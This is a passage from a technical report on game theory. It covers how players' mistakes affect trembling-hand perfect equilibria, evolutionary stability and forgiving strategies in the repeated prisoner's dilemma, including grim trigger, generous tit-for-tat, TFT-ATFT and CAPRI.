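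If a slip changes a player's whole plan, Ann's most likely slip could be to the plan "continue, then defect". Bob would then be right to stop whenever she continues, and Ann would be right to stop at once. This pair of plans passes the trembling-hand test but is not subgame perfect.

Selten avoided this by treating each decision point as if a separate player chose there, with an independent tremble. He called this description of the game the agent normal form. In it, a slip at Ann's first move gives Bob no information about her last one. He still expects her to cooperate there with probability 1 − ε, so he continues.

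Every forgiving strategy in a repeated game relies on players treating an unexpected move as a mistake. After Ann defects by accident, Bob has to expect her to follow the strategy from then on. Under forward induction, Bob would instead interpret her defection as a deliberate attempt to influence later play.

With trembles at every move, players also have to allow for their own future mistakes. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that a move-by-move perfect equilibrium can therefore include a weakly dominated strategy, one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. A player may avoid a good line of play because they might make a mistake later in it. This caution makes sense in a repeated game, since a player who trembles once in a hundred rounds will keep doing so.

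Selten's definition covers finite games, but a repeated game has infinitely many histories. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) extends the definition to infinite games in which moves far in the future hardly affect payoffs, as happens under discounting. It proves that an approximate equilibrium that is trembling-hand perfect is also subgame perfect to the same degree of approximation.

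### Why strict equilibria survive small error rates

For most strategies in this subject, we can check robustness to trembles without constructing sequences of perturbed games. Trembling-hand perfection is stricter than subgame perfection only where a player is indifferent between two moves, because a tiny chance of error can then make one of them better. If every deviation, after every history, lowers the player's payoff, small trembles cannot make any deviation profitable. For a pair of strategies that we can draw as a finite machine, the proof takes five steps.

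1. Combine the two strategies into one machine, in which each state prescribes a move for both players. Mutual punishment of length K = 2 has three states: cooperating, first round of punishment and second round of punishment.
2. In each state, each player has one alternative move. By the one-shot deviation principle, which holds with trembles too because of discounting, a machine with n states has only 2n inequalities to check.
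3. Without trembles, each inequality holds with some slack, because the equilibrium is strict. The number of inequalities is finite, so the smallest slack is above zero.
4. With trembles, the value of a state is the expected payoff in this round plus δ times the expected value of the next state. This gives n linear equations for each player, whose coefficients change smoothly with ε. Because δ is below 1, they always have exactly one solution, which also changes continuously with ε.
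5. Each slack is a difference between such values, so it changes continuously too. Every slack therefore stays above zero for all ε up to some positive limit.

Below that limit, the strategies are strictly optimal after every history, including those that only mistakes can produce. They therefore remain best replies as ε shrinks to zero, as Selten's definition requires.

The result holds even if the chance of a slip varies with the history, as long as it never exceeds a small ε. Play is the same with and without trembles until the first slip, so with payoffs between 0 and 5, trembles change the value of a state by at most 10ε/(1 − δ)². Strict equilibria of this kind therefore remain equilibria when ε is small enough, whatever the pattern of trembles.

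Step 3 relies on the strategy having finitely many states. With infinitely many, each state may have some slack, but the slack may shrink towards zero across states, and then no single error rate is small enough for all of them. Step 3 also relies on strict incentives, which the best limited retaliation plans lack.

#### How much slack two rounds of punishment leave

Let K = 2 and δ = 0.8, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without trembles, a defector gains 2 points and loses 2 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 2.88 points during the punishment, so the slack is 0.88. A player who cooperates during the punishment loses 1 point, so the slack there is 1.

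Now let both players tremble with probability ε, and let the punishment run on a fixed clock. A player in the cooperating state does at least as well by cooperating if

2 − ε ≤ δ(1 − ε) × (1 + δ)(2 − 4ε) / (1 + δ(1 + δ)(2ε − ε²)).

The left side is the gain from defecting, which falls slightly because the other player may defect by mistake in the same round. The right side, the expected loss, falls much faster, for three reasons. The other player's mistake may start a punishment even without the defection, which gives the factor 1 − ε. Mistakes also make cooperative rounds a little worse and punishment rounds a little better, which reduces the difference between them from 2 to 2 − 4ε. Future mistakes will interrupt cooperation, so there is less of it to lose, which accounts for the denominator.

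| Tremble probability ε | Loss from defecting | Gain from defecting | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 2.56 | 1.98 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 1.63 | 1.90 | −0.27 |

The slack reaches zero just below ε = 0.07. In the punishment rounds it grows to 1 + ε, because defecting gains 2 points when the other player cooperates by mistake, so players in those rounds always have an incentive to defect as the strategy requires.

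The highest error rate at which a punishment still deters depends on how far δ exceeds the minimum needed without mistakes. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of punishment deter at error rates up to about 9.6 percent. At δ = 0.62, just above the minimum for K = 2, they deter only at error rates below about 0.1 percent. The shortest punishment that deters without mistakes may therefore need to be one round longer when mistakes are possible.

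### Recovery and incentive robustness are independent

Under grim trigger, a single tremble ends cooperation for good, but the strategy is still trembling-hand perfect. When δ is above 1/2, every deviation from it lowers the player's payoff, and its machine has two states, so the persistence argument applies. It also remains an equilibrium at higher error rates than the two-round punishment does, because its harsher punishment gives it more slack. At δ = 0.8, the limit is about 18 percent for grim trigger and 7 percent for the two-round punishment.

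Generous tit-for-tat has the opposite combination. It cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it forgives (cooperates anyway) with a fixed probability. For example, players might forgive with probability 2/3 in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

If Ann defects by mistake, Bob retaliates with probability 1/3. If he does, Ann retaliates with probability 1/3, and so on. The chance that retaliation continues falls by two-thirds each round, to about 1 percent after four rounds, and a mistake provokes half a retaliation on average. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two strategies of this generous type always return to mutual cooperation, unlike grim trigger and tit-for-tat. At ε = 0.01, the pair averages 1.97 points a round out of a possible 2.

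But without discounting, Ann does equally well whether she cooperates or defects. Each time she cooperates with Bob, she loses 1 point but raises the chance that he cooperates in the next round from 2/3 to 1, which gains her an average of 1/3 × 3 = 1 point. If she cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, her long-run average is 3 × (2/3 + x/3) − x = 2, whatever x is. A strategy that fixes the other player's payoff in this way is an equalizer, and the general formula in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) gives the same probabilities for these payoffs.

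Trembles break the tie in favor of defection. If Bob makes mistakes too, he cooperates with probability 1 − ε after Ann cooperates and 2/3 − ε/3 after she defects. The difference is (1 − 2ε)/3, so Ann gets back only 1 − 2ε points for each point she gives up by cooperating. Always defecting is therefore her best reply at any positive error rate, though the gain is small. At ε = 0.01, she earns about 1.99 points a round by always defecting and 1.97 by always cooperating.

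Discounting has the same effect even without mistakes. At δ = 0.9, Ann averages 2.1 points by always defecting and 2 by cooperating. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) defines a partner strategy as one that never defects first and never lets the other player earn R or more while its user earns less than R. A strategy with a one-round memory qualifies if two expressions in the payoffs and δ are both negative. For this version of generous tit-for-tat, both equal 1 − δ, which is zero without discounting and positive with it.

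No other forgiveness probability makes the incentives strict. If Bob forgives more often, Ann defects. If he forgives only half the time, Ann does best to cooperate, but Bob has no reason to retaliate against a partner who uses the same rule. At δ = 0.9, retaliating saves him 1 point now and costs him 0.9 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.35 points in the next round. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that without discounting or errors, every forgiveness probability up to 1 − c/b makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. With rare errors, most strategies of this kind are only approximate equilibria, because a player who always forgives does slightly better.

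More generally, a player who randomises has to be indifferent between the two moves, so a randomising strategy can never be strict. If the environment changes, the players can restore the tie by adjusting their probabilities, but only if they know the new values exactly. Here Bob must forgive with probability 0.630 at δ = 0.9 without trembles, and 0.622 when each player trembles 1 percent of the time. Perception errors add another quantity that the probabilities must match, as the formulas in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) show. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) proves that when a punishment requires the punishers to randomise, the future payoffs that keep them indifferent must match the exact discount factor.

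| Strategy | Does play return to cooperation after one tremble? | Is it strictly optimal at small error rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | No | Yes, if δ > 0.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-tat | No | No |
| Mutual punishment, K = 2 | Yes | Yes, if δ > 0.618 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes, if δ > 0.667 |

Contrite tit-for-tat qualifies because the two players' standings form a four-state machine, and the conditions in each state hold strictly when δ is above 2/3.

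### Rare mistakes or patient players

Grim trigger's payoff when players make mistakes depends on whether the tremble probability ε is smaller or larger than the players' impatience, 1 − δ, because this determines whether a tremble is likely while future payoffs still matter. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, calculate the weight that discounting puts on the rounds from the first mistake onward. If p = 1 − ε is the chance that a player carries out a move correctly, this weight is (1 − p²)/(1 − δp²). When δ is the probability of another round, the same expression is the chance that a mistake happens before the game ends. With trembles in 1 percent of moves, it is 17 percent at δ = 0.9, 67 percent at δ = 0.99 and 95 percent at δ = 0.999.

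The table gives the average discounted payoff per round of two grim-trigger players in the running example.

| Tremble probability ε | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.69 | 1.69 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 2.96 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.10 |
| 0.0001 | 3.00 | 2.96 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Down each column, mistakes become rarer while patience stays the same, and the payoff approaches R = 3. Along each row, players become more patient while the error rate stays the same, and the payoff falls almost to P = 1. When ε is close to 0 and δ is close to 1, the payoff can be anything between the two. Mutual punishment with K = 2 earns between 2.91 and 3 everywhere in the table, so the order of limits makes almost no difference to it.

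Fixing δ and letting ε go to zero suits short relationships and Selten's question of whether an equilibrium makes sense only because the model leaves out mistakes. Two firms that expect to deal with each other ten times, and make a mistake once in a thousand moves, will probably never see one, so grim trigger works well for them. Fixing ε and letting δ go to 1 is better for studying how much cooperation a strategy delivers in a long relationship, where mistakes are certain to happen. A claim that a strategy is "efficient" with "rare" errors and "patient" players is incomplete unless it specifies the order of the limits. For a real case, we can skip the limits and compare 2ε with 1 − δ.

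The order of limits changes grim trigger's payoff much more than its incentives. At ε = 0.01, the loss from a deliberate defection rises to about 97 points as δ approaches 1, while the gain stays at 1.99. The players keep defecting because each would lose a point by trying to cooperate alone.

This conclusion assumes that players make mistakes only in single moves. If they can mistakenly follow a different strategy altogether, patience does weaken grim trigger's incentives. Suppose Ann and Bob are stuck in the endless punishment, and Ann cooperates once to see whether Bob responds. She loses 1 point in that round. If Bob is mistakenly following a strategy that would answer by cooperating for good, she could gain 2 points in every later round, which is worth 18 points at δ = 0.9 and 198 at δ = 0.99. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that Bob is following such a strategy is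 above 5.6 percent at δ = 0.9, but above only 0.5 percent at δ = 0.99.

Norman (2018), in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, proves this for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. The attempt does not lower that average, so grim trigger fails a test that requires robustness to every pattern of mistakes. Permanent defection also fails, while a set of strategies similar to win-stay lose-shift contains one that passes. Norman proves only a weaker form of the result for players who discount the future.

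## Do trembles create equilibria or destroy them?

Mistakes can rule out familiar equilibria, since grim trigger and permanent defection both fail Norman's test. They cannot rule out all equilibria, at least under Selten's definition. Defecting in every round is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at any δ, and every deviation loses the player a point, so it is also trembling-hand perfect. The important question is which cooperative equilibria exist when players can make mistakes. Mistakes eliminate those that depend on payoff ties, but they also stabilise some strategies that would otherwise disappear from a population.

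### What the existence theorems guarantee

Selten proved in 1965 that every game with finitely many moves and rounds has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine extended this to infinitely many rounds in 1983, as *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) recounts. Selten's 1975 theorem on trembling-hand perfection also covers only finite games, but discounting makes a repeated game close enough to a finite one for similar results to hold. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) gives a short existence proof for sequential equilibrium, a close relative of trembling-hand perfection. In a sequential equilibrium, players act optimally given their beliefs about earlier moves, and those beliefs must be the limit of what they would believe if everyone trembled, as the trembles shrink to zero.

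1. Cut the game off after n rounds. The result is a finite game, so it has an equilibrium.
2. Let n grow. Each player has finitely many moves and there are only countably many histories, so we can pick out a sequence of these equilibria whose prescriptions converge at every history.
3. Discounting makes payoffs after round n negligible. A deviation that gains nothing in the long finite games therefore gains nothing in the limit.

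In the prisoner's dilemma, each shortened game has a known last round, so its only equilibrium is to defect throughout. The limit of these equilibria is permanent defection. This construction therefore proves that an equilibrium exists but does not produce a cooperative one.

#### Infinitely many actions

Selten's definition of perfect equilibrium requires players to choose every action with positive probability. That is impossible if they can choose any level of cooperation between 0 and 1, because there are uncountably many levels. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, extend the definition to such games, and their version agrees with Selten's when the action sets are finite. They prove that a perfect equilibrium exists under standard continuity and compactness conditions. Carbonell-Nicolau proves existence for a class of games with discontinuous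 payoffs.

Some games with several stages have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries* (Fabbri and Moroni, 2024) adapts an example from Harris, Reny and Robson (1995). The first player picks zero or a number of the form 1/n or −1/n, while the second guesses whether the third will later go left or right. The third and fourth players then see the number and each go left or right. Both prefer left if the number is negative and right if it is positive, and are indifferent if it is zero. The first player wants the guess to be wrong and the last two players to make the same choice, but gets a slightly lower payoff for picking a number far from zero.

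The first player would like to choose a tiny positive number or its negative with equal probability. A smaller positive number always gives a higher payoff, but there is no smallest one. At exactly zero, the last two players no longer have a signal that lets them randomise together. If they settle on one side instead, the second player guesses it, and the first player gains by moving to the other side of zero.

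Fabbri and Moroni find that a little independent noise in what each player observes, not in the moves themselves, creates an equilibrium where there was none. Their general theorem covers games with finitely or countably many actions and a finite bound on total expected payoffs, which discounting ensures. It also requires that the players' private signals are not too tightly linked and respond smoothly to past moves. The repeated prisoner's dilemma easily satisfies these conditions.

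#### Random timing and deadlines

In revision games, players get chances to move at random times in a continuous interval. *Existence of trembling hand equilibrium in revision games with imperfect information* (Moroni, 2015) proves that trembling-hand equilibria exist in a large class of these games. The class includes games where players cannot see their opponents' moves or revision chances, or do not know how often those chances arrive. *Existence of trembling hand perfect and sequential equilibrium in games* (Moroni, 2019) proves that both trembling-hand perfect and sequential equilibria exist in continuous-time games with random chances to move before a deadline.

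Moroni (2020), in *Existence of Trembling hand perfect and sequential equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proves the existence of both kinds of equilibrium in stochastic games, where a changing state affects the players' payoffs and options. The players don't need a public signal, such as a coin toss that everyone sees, to coordinate their choices. If the game meets further regularity conditions, a sequence of finite games approximates its equilibria.

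Lovo and Tomala (2015), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Revision Games*, study games in which everyone sees all moves, states and revision times. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions and a correlating signal, there is an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state and the time left. From it they construct a subgame-perfect equilibrium that needs no signal. With complete information, Moroni (2019) also finds an equilibrium that depends only on the state and the time. Limited retaliation doesn't have this form, because players need to remember when the deviation happened.

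None of these theorems settles whether cooperation survives a deadline. In a revision game with the running payoffs, the equilibrium they guarantee is permanent defection.

### Equilibria that depend on ties

Tit-for-tat depends on players being indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and trembles upset that indifference, just as they do for generous tit-for-tat. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an error rate of ε raises the only discount factor at which tit-for-tat is subgame perfect from 1/3 to 1/(3(1 − 2ε)), so at a fixed discount factor any change in the error rate destroys the equilibrium. Belief-free equilibria, a family of strategies for players who may see different histories, have the same weakness.

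The same sensitivity can appear when players take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) compares simultaneous and alternating moves for players who remember one round. Without errors, the same strategies enforce cooperation in both games. With errors, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game if the benefit of cooperation is large enough and errors are rare. In the alternating game, a cooperative strategy must randomise after mutual defection to be a Nash equilibrium, with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate, and none of these equilibrium strategies is evolutionarily stable.

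### Why nothing is stable without mistakes

Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition than equilibrium. Any rare alternative must do worse than the common strategy, because one that does equally well can spread by chance. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy without randomisation meets this condition. Dal Bó and Pujals explain that for any strategy there is another that differs from it only after histories the two never reach when they play each other. The two earn the same, so selection cannot keep the alternative out.

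Unconditional cooperators can enter a population of grim-trigger players. Nobody defects, so the newcomers' unwillingness to punish doesn't affect payoffs, and at δ = 0.9 both types earn 30 points against everyone. Their share may then drift up to q before a few permanent defectors arrive. A defector earns 14 points against grim trigger and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, or 14 + 36q on average. When q is above 4/9, this exceeds 30 and defection spreads.

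Biologists call this an indirect invasion, in which a harmless variant opens the way for a harmful one. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a proof that no strategy in the simultaneous game resists every indirect invasion if any strategy is allowed. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes a fifteen-year series of such proofs for long-term relationships. One response is to accept ties and require only that no newcomer does strictly better at first. Bendor and Swistak did this and found that cooperative strategies that retaliate are the most robust.

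*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) instead breaks the ties by assuming that players who earn the same from two strategies prefer the one with fewer states. Always defecting, which needs only one state, is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. When everyone plays grim trigger, the punishing state is never used, so a player who prefers simplicity drops it and becomes an unconditional cooperator, whom defectors can exploit.

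### How mistakes stop the drift

Mistakes can send cooperating players into the punishing state. If every move can go wrong, every history occurs with positive probability, so two strategies that prescribe different moves after any history will eventually behave differently. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* builds on this fact.

If each player in the grim-trigger population trembles in 1 percent of moves, two grim-trigger players expect 26.9 points each, while an unconditional cooperator who meets a grim-trigger player expects 25.4. After the first slip, the cooperator keeps cooperating with a partner who will defect forever, and earns almost nothing instead of about 1 point a round. Rare unconditional cooperators therefore die out before they become common enough for defectors to invade.

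Always-defect also meets Boyd's condition, since it is its own best response after every history. Mistakes allow cooperative strategies to be stable, but they do not favour cooperation by themselves. Dal Bó and Pujals point out that Boyd and, later, Kim found many subgame-perfect strategies that are evolutionarily stable at a given level of patience and error rate.

Some payoff ties also remain when players make mistakes. Suppose players care only about their long-run average payoff, and a population uses an all-or-none strategy. A variant that defects for the first ten rounds and then follows the rule earns the same average, because ten rounds do not change the average over an infinite game. All-or-none strategies are therefore evolutionarily stable in the strict sense only if players also discount the future, so that every round affects their payoff. With discounting, rare trembles and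 a long enough punishment, every departure from the rule lowers the player's payoff.

### Fudenberg and Maskin's case for cooperation

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, used mistakes to narrow the set of stable strategies. Their players make infinitely rare mistakes, see the moves actually made, care about average payoffs without discounting, and use strategies with finitely many states. Players compare two strategies first by their payoffs without mistakes. If those are equal, they compare payoffs after one mistake, then after two, and so on. A strategy is stable if no small group of newcomers does better by this comparison, though newcomers may do equally well. In terms of the earlier limits, mistakes become rare faster than players become patient.

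Fudenberg and Maskin call an outcome efficient if it gives the two players the highest possible total payoff. They prove that a stable strategy must earn at least the lowest payoff that either player gets in any efficient outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome, with a total of 6, so a stable strategy must earn 3 a round.

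#### A strategy that mistakes expose

Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, illustrates the argument with a strategy called ALT. Two ALT players both cooperate, then both defect, and so on, averaging 2 points a round with our payoffs. If either player breaks the pattern, both defect forever.

Without mistakes, no newcomer can do better against ALT than ALT does against itself, because leaving the pattern brings endless punishment and keeping to it earns the same payoff. Similar strategies with longer runs of defection between the cooperative rounds have payoffs as close to 1 as we like, so a population can get stuck at almost any level of inefficiency.

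Suppose that trembles sometimes break the pattern, and introduce newcomers who play like ALT until a break occurs. In the round after a break, a newcomer cooperates once as an offer. If the other player also cooperates in that round, both cooperate from then on. If not, the newcomer defects forever, as ALT does. The table gives each player's payoff from the round of the offer onward at δ = 0.9, ignoring further mistakes.

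| | Against ALT | Against a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| ALT | 10 | 14 |
| Newcomer | 9 | 30 |

Making the offer loses 1 point when an ALT player ignores it and gains 16 points when another newcomer accepts it. Without discounting, the single lost point does not affect the average, so even a tiny group of newcomers does better than ALT.

#### The general proof

The same idea works against any inefficient strategy. Bernergård (2010) sets out the steps in a summary of the 1990 article with the same title. A strategy with finitely many states has a worst history, after which two players who use it earn the least. A newcomer follows the strategy until that history occurs, then signals with an unexpected move. If the other player recognises the signal, both switch to efficient play. If not, the newcomer goes back to the original strategy. The signal may lead to a different history, but no history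 is worse than the one the newcomer started from, so the newcomer's average payoff cannot fall.

The argument relies on finite complexity because a strategy with infinitely many states might have no worst history, only a series of ever worse ones. It also relies on mistakes, because without them the worst history might never occur and the newcomers would have no chance to gain.

Under Selten's definition, a strategy can be robust to trembles without ever returning to cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin's stability requires recovery in the prisoner's dilemma, because even the worst history must lead back to an average of 3. Grim trigger fails for the same reason as ALT. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until the first slip and then take turns defecting, for an average of 2.5. An unconditional cooperator paired with a tit-for-tat player averages 3, because cooperation resumes after a slip by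 either of them. Against tit-for-tat, both strategies earn the same without mistakes, but the unconditional cooperator earns more after one.

Win-stay lose-shift works with Maskin's payoffs, T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, because two players who use it return to cooperation after any slip, and a permanent defector averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 against it, less than the 2 that a cooperator earns. With the payoffs used in the rest of this report, a defector punished for one round earns as much as a cooperator, but two rounds of punishment deter defection and still allow the return to cooperation that the argument requires. Contrite tit-for-tat also recovers from any slip, so it leaves no inefficient history for newcomers to exploit.

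#### How patience reconciles the two results

Boyd finds that always-defect is stable, while Fudenberg and Maskin find that it is not, because they make different assumptions about how patient the players are and how many newcomers arrive. In the table, newcomers who make up a share x of the population earn more than ALT when 9 + 21x > 10 + 4x, or x > 1/17 (about 5.9 percent). The error rate hardly affects this threshold, because it mainly changes how often the pattern breaks, and the comparison starts after a break. At δ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.5 percent, and it falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

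The same calculation applies to grim trigger after a slip, and to always-defect if the newcomers make their offer in the first round. At any fixed δ below 1, a small enough group of newcomers fails, as Boyd's result implies. But a group of any fixed size, however small, succeeds once the players are patient enough.

The 1990 article treats mistakes and impatience as infinitesimal. Maskin reports that he and Fudenberg later extended the result to small positive values of both. The payoff of a stable strategy then comes as close as we like to the efficient level if the tremble probability and the discount rate are small enough. They also prove that stable strategies with approximately these payoffs exist.

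#### When players see different moves

Maskin (2010), in *Culture, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, repeats the ALT argument with perception errors instead of trembles, and the newcomer then needs a better strategy. Suppose a newcomer and an ALT player both defect, as the pattern requires, but the newcomer wrongly sees the ALT player cooperate. The newcomer thinks the pattern has broken and offers to cooperate in the next round. The ALT player also cooperates in that round, but only because the pattern calls for it.

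The newcomer takes this as acceptance and cooperates from then on. One round later, the ALT player defects on schedule, sees the newcomer cooperate, and starts the endless punishment. The newcomer then earns 0 in every round, less than the 1 that an ALT player would get. Such an offer is safe only if both players know that something has gone wrong.

### When less cooperation is stable

Outside the prisoner's dilemma, a stable strategy can be well below full efficiency. In a game Maskin describes, two players earn 2 points each if both choose action d, but if one chooses a and the other b, one player earns 4 and the other 1. That total of 5 is the highest possible, so the lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is only 1.

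One strategy plays d until someone deviates, then gives the deviator 1 point a round and the other player 4 forever. It is stable when mistakes are rare and players are patient, although its users earn a total of 4 a round while playing d, when they could earn 5. Newcomers cannot gain by offering something better after a mistake. The punishment is already efficient, so any change that helped the deviator would hurt the other player, who would refuse it.

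The prisoner's dilemma has no such punishment. If one player exploits the other forever, they earn a total of 5 points a round, less than the 6 from mutual cooperation, so both can gain by returning to cooperation and sharing the difference. Penance therefore works in this game only because it is temporary.

### Resisting every combination of newcomers

Fudenberg and Maskin consider one kind of newcomer at a time, but the indirect invasion of grim trigger involved two. Dal Bó and Pujals allow any finite mix of alternatives and drop the limit on complexity. In their model, strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. A strategy has a uniformly large basin of attraction if it takes over again whenever its share of the population is above some fixed level below 1. The same level must work for every mix of rivals, however patient the players are and however rare their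 mistakes.

Every strategy that never forgives, including always-defect and grim trigger, fails this test. Patient players lose too much by punishing forever when a forgiving rival strategy can recover cooperation. For symmetric strategies, which prescribe the same move to both players after every history, Dal Bó and Pujals prove that the frequency of cooperation must approach 1 after every history. They prove weaker results for asymmetric strategies, such as those that punish only the offender.

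Dal Bó and Pujals also prove that win-stay lose-shift has a uniformly large basin if mistakes are rare enough. This result cannot apply to the running payoffs, because one round of punishment is too short for them. The proof compares strategies three at a time. They show that comparing pairs is not enough, because a strategy can beat each of two rivals separately and still lose when both are present and one helps the other.

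### Starting again after a mismatch

The results so far show which strategies resist invasion, but a population that starts with many strategies might settle on any of the stable ones. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) study this in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*. In their model, each player follows a fixed sequence of moves, such as defect, defect, then cooperate forever, and both players restart their sequences whenever their moves differ.

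A cooperative sequence has to begin with a "hazing period" of mutual defection, because otherwise a defector could exploit a partner, restart and do it again without penalty. Patient players need a hazing period longer than (T − R)/(R − P) rounds, which means at least two with our payoffs. In general, the condition for deterring a defection once cooperation has begun is the length condition for mutual punishment, with the hazing period in place of K. But here players lose payoff to the punishment at the start as well as after a mismatch.

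Longer hazing lowers the payoff of those who use it but makes permanent defectors easier to displace. The table uses Russell and colleagues' formula at δ = 0.9 to show the minimum share of cooperators, among cooperators and permanent defectors combined, at which cooperators grow relative to permanent defectors. This share does not depend on the rest of the population, because the two groups behave identically until the hazing ends and so earn the same against everyone else.

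| Rounds of hazing | Total payoff of two cooperators, each | Share needed to gain on permanent defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | Never enough |
| 2 | 26.2 | 41% |
| 3 | 24.6 | 26% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 9% |

A permanent defector exploits a cooperator once per restart, so a longer hazing period makes both the cooperator's losses and the defector's gains less frequent. Russell and colleagues find that longer hazing also helps across whole populations, where sequences with more hazing than necessary have larger basins of attraction than the sequence with the highest payoff.

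Their players make no mistakes, which favours long hazing. If players tremble, every slip during cooperation sends both back to the beginning, so long hazing lowers payoffs as much as long mutual punishment does.

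## Can a strategy forgive mistakes without being exploited?

Subgame perfection ensures that nobody gains by departing from a strategy, but an opponent who departs can still score more than the player who follows it. Suppose Ann answers defections with two rounds of mutual defection and Bob always defects. He exploits her every third round and averages 7/3 points, while she averages 2/3. Bob would average 3 by cooperating, but he may be stubborn or care more about beating Ann than about his own total. Always defecting can also succeed in a small population where strategies spread by earning more than their neighbours.

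### Three demands on a strategy

Yi and colleagues ask a strategy for three things:

- **Efficiency.** Two players who both use it average close to R as the error rate goes to zero.
- **Defensibility.** As long as its user makes no mistakes, no opponent earns more than the user in the long run, however complex the opponent's strategy.
- **Distinguishability.** Its user earns more than an unconditional cooperator, by a margin that does not vanish as errors become rare. Otherwise unconditional cooperators can drift into the population and make it easy prey for defectors.

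*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) calls a strategy that meets the first two demands a friendly rival. Without discounting, and as errors become vanishingly rare, two friendly rivals are in a Nash equilibrium. In the running example, two players can never earn more than 6 points a round between them. If Bob cannot earn more than Ann, he cannot earn more than 3, which he gets by using the same strategy as her. The proof does not use the exact payoffs, so a player can use a friendly rival strategy without knowing them, whereas the forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat has to be tuned to them.

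A strategy that remembers only one round and does not randomise cannot be both efficient and defensible. To be efficient, it must cooperate after mutual cooperation. To be defensible, it must defect after being exploited, or a permanent defector would exploit it every round. It must also defect after mutual defection, or the same defector would exploit it every second round. The only choice left is what to do after exploiting the other player. Cooperating gives tit-for-tat and defecting gives grim trigger, and neither is efficient.

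Contrite tit-for-tat is efficient, and it is defensible because an opponent who exploits it must then cooperate through a defection to restore cooperation. But its players must keep track of who is in good standing, and they treat unconditional cooperators almost exactly as they treat each other. Yi and colleagues looked for a strategy that needs only the players' recent moves.

### Two rounds of memory: TFT-ATFT

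Of the 65,536 non-random strategies with a two-round memory, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. Four of the eight also meet the third requirement. These four differ only in what they do after both players make a mistake in the same round, and only one of them then returns to cooperation.

Yi and colleagues call it TFT-ATFT, for tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat. Ann normally copies Bob's last move. After defecting by mistake, she does the opposite of his last move. She goes back to copying when both have cooperated again, or when Bob defects twice in a row while she cooperates. If she slips in round 3 and Bob uses the same strategy, play continues as follows.

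| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | **D** | D | C | C | C |
| Bob | C | C | D | D | C | C |

Bob copies Ann's previous move throughout. Ann's second defection keeps them from taking turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would after a single mistake. Each player earns 6 points over rounds 3 to 5 instead of 9, so neither ends up ahead.

Ann needs two rounds of memory to recognise her own mistake. She uses the moves of two rounds ago to work out what tit-for-tat prescribed last round, then compares that with what she did. Bob cannot trigger her apology, because she apologises only after departing from her own strategy. She can therefore announce the rule in advance without becoming easier to exploit.

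An unconditional cooperator does not retaliate against Ann's second defection, so she keeps defecting. Only a slip by Ann starts this run of defections, but a slip by either player ends it, so when errors are rare it takes up a third of all rounds. Over all rounds, Ann averages about 3.67 points and the cooperator 2.

Yi and colleagues let TFT-ATFT compete with all 16 non-random strategies that remember one round, at an error rate of 1 percent. TFT-ATFT took over almost the whole population in 99.3 percent of the 4,854 starting mixtures they tested.

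### CAPRI

There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ non-random strategies with a three-round memory. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to find that about 7 trillion of them, or one in 2.6 million, are friendly rivals. About 4.3 trillion of these also satisfy distinguishability. These return to cooperation after a single slip in 839 different ways, and the most common is also the shortest.

CAPRI is one of the strategies that recover in this shortest way. Its name comes from its five rules:

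1. **Cooperate** after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. **Accept** punishment after defecting by mistake from mutual cooperation, and keep cooperating.
3. **Punish** a player who defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again if that player accepted the punishment.
4. **Recover** by cooperating when either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. **Defect** in all other cases.

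If Ann slips in round 4 and both players use CAPRI, she accepts one round of punishment, just as a contrite player would.

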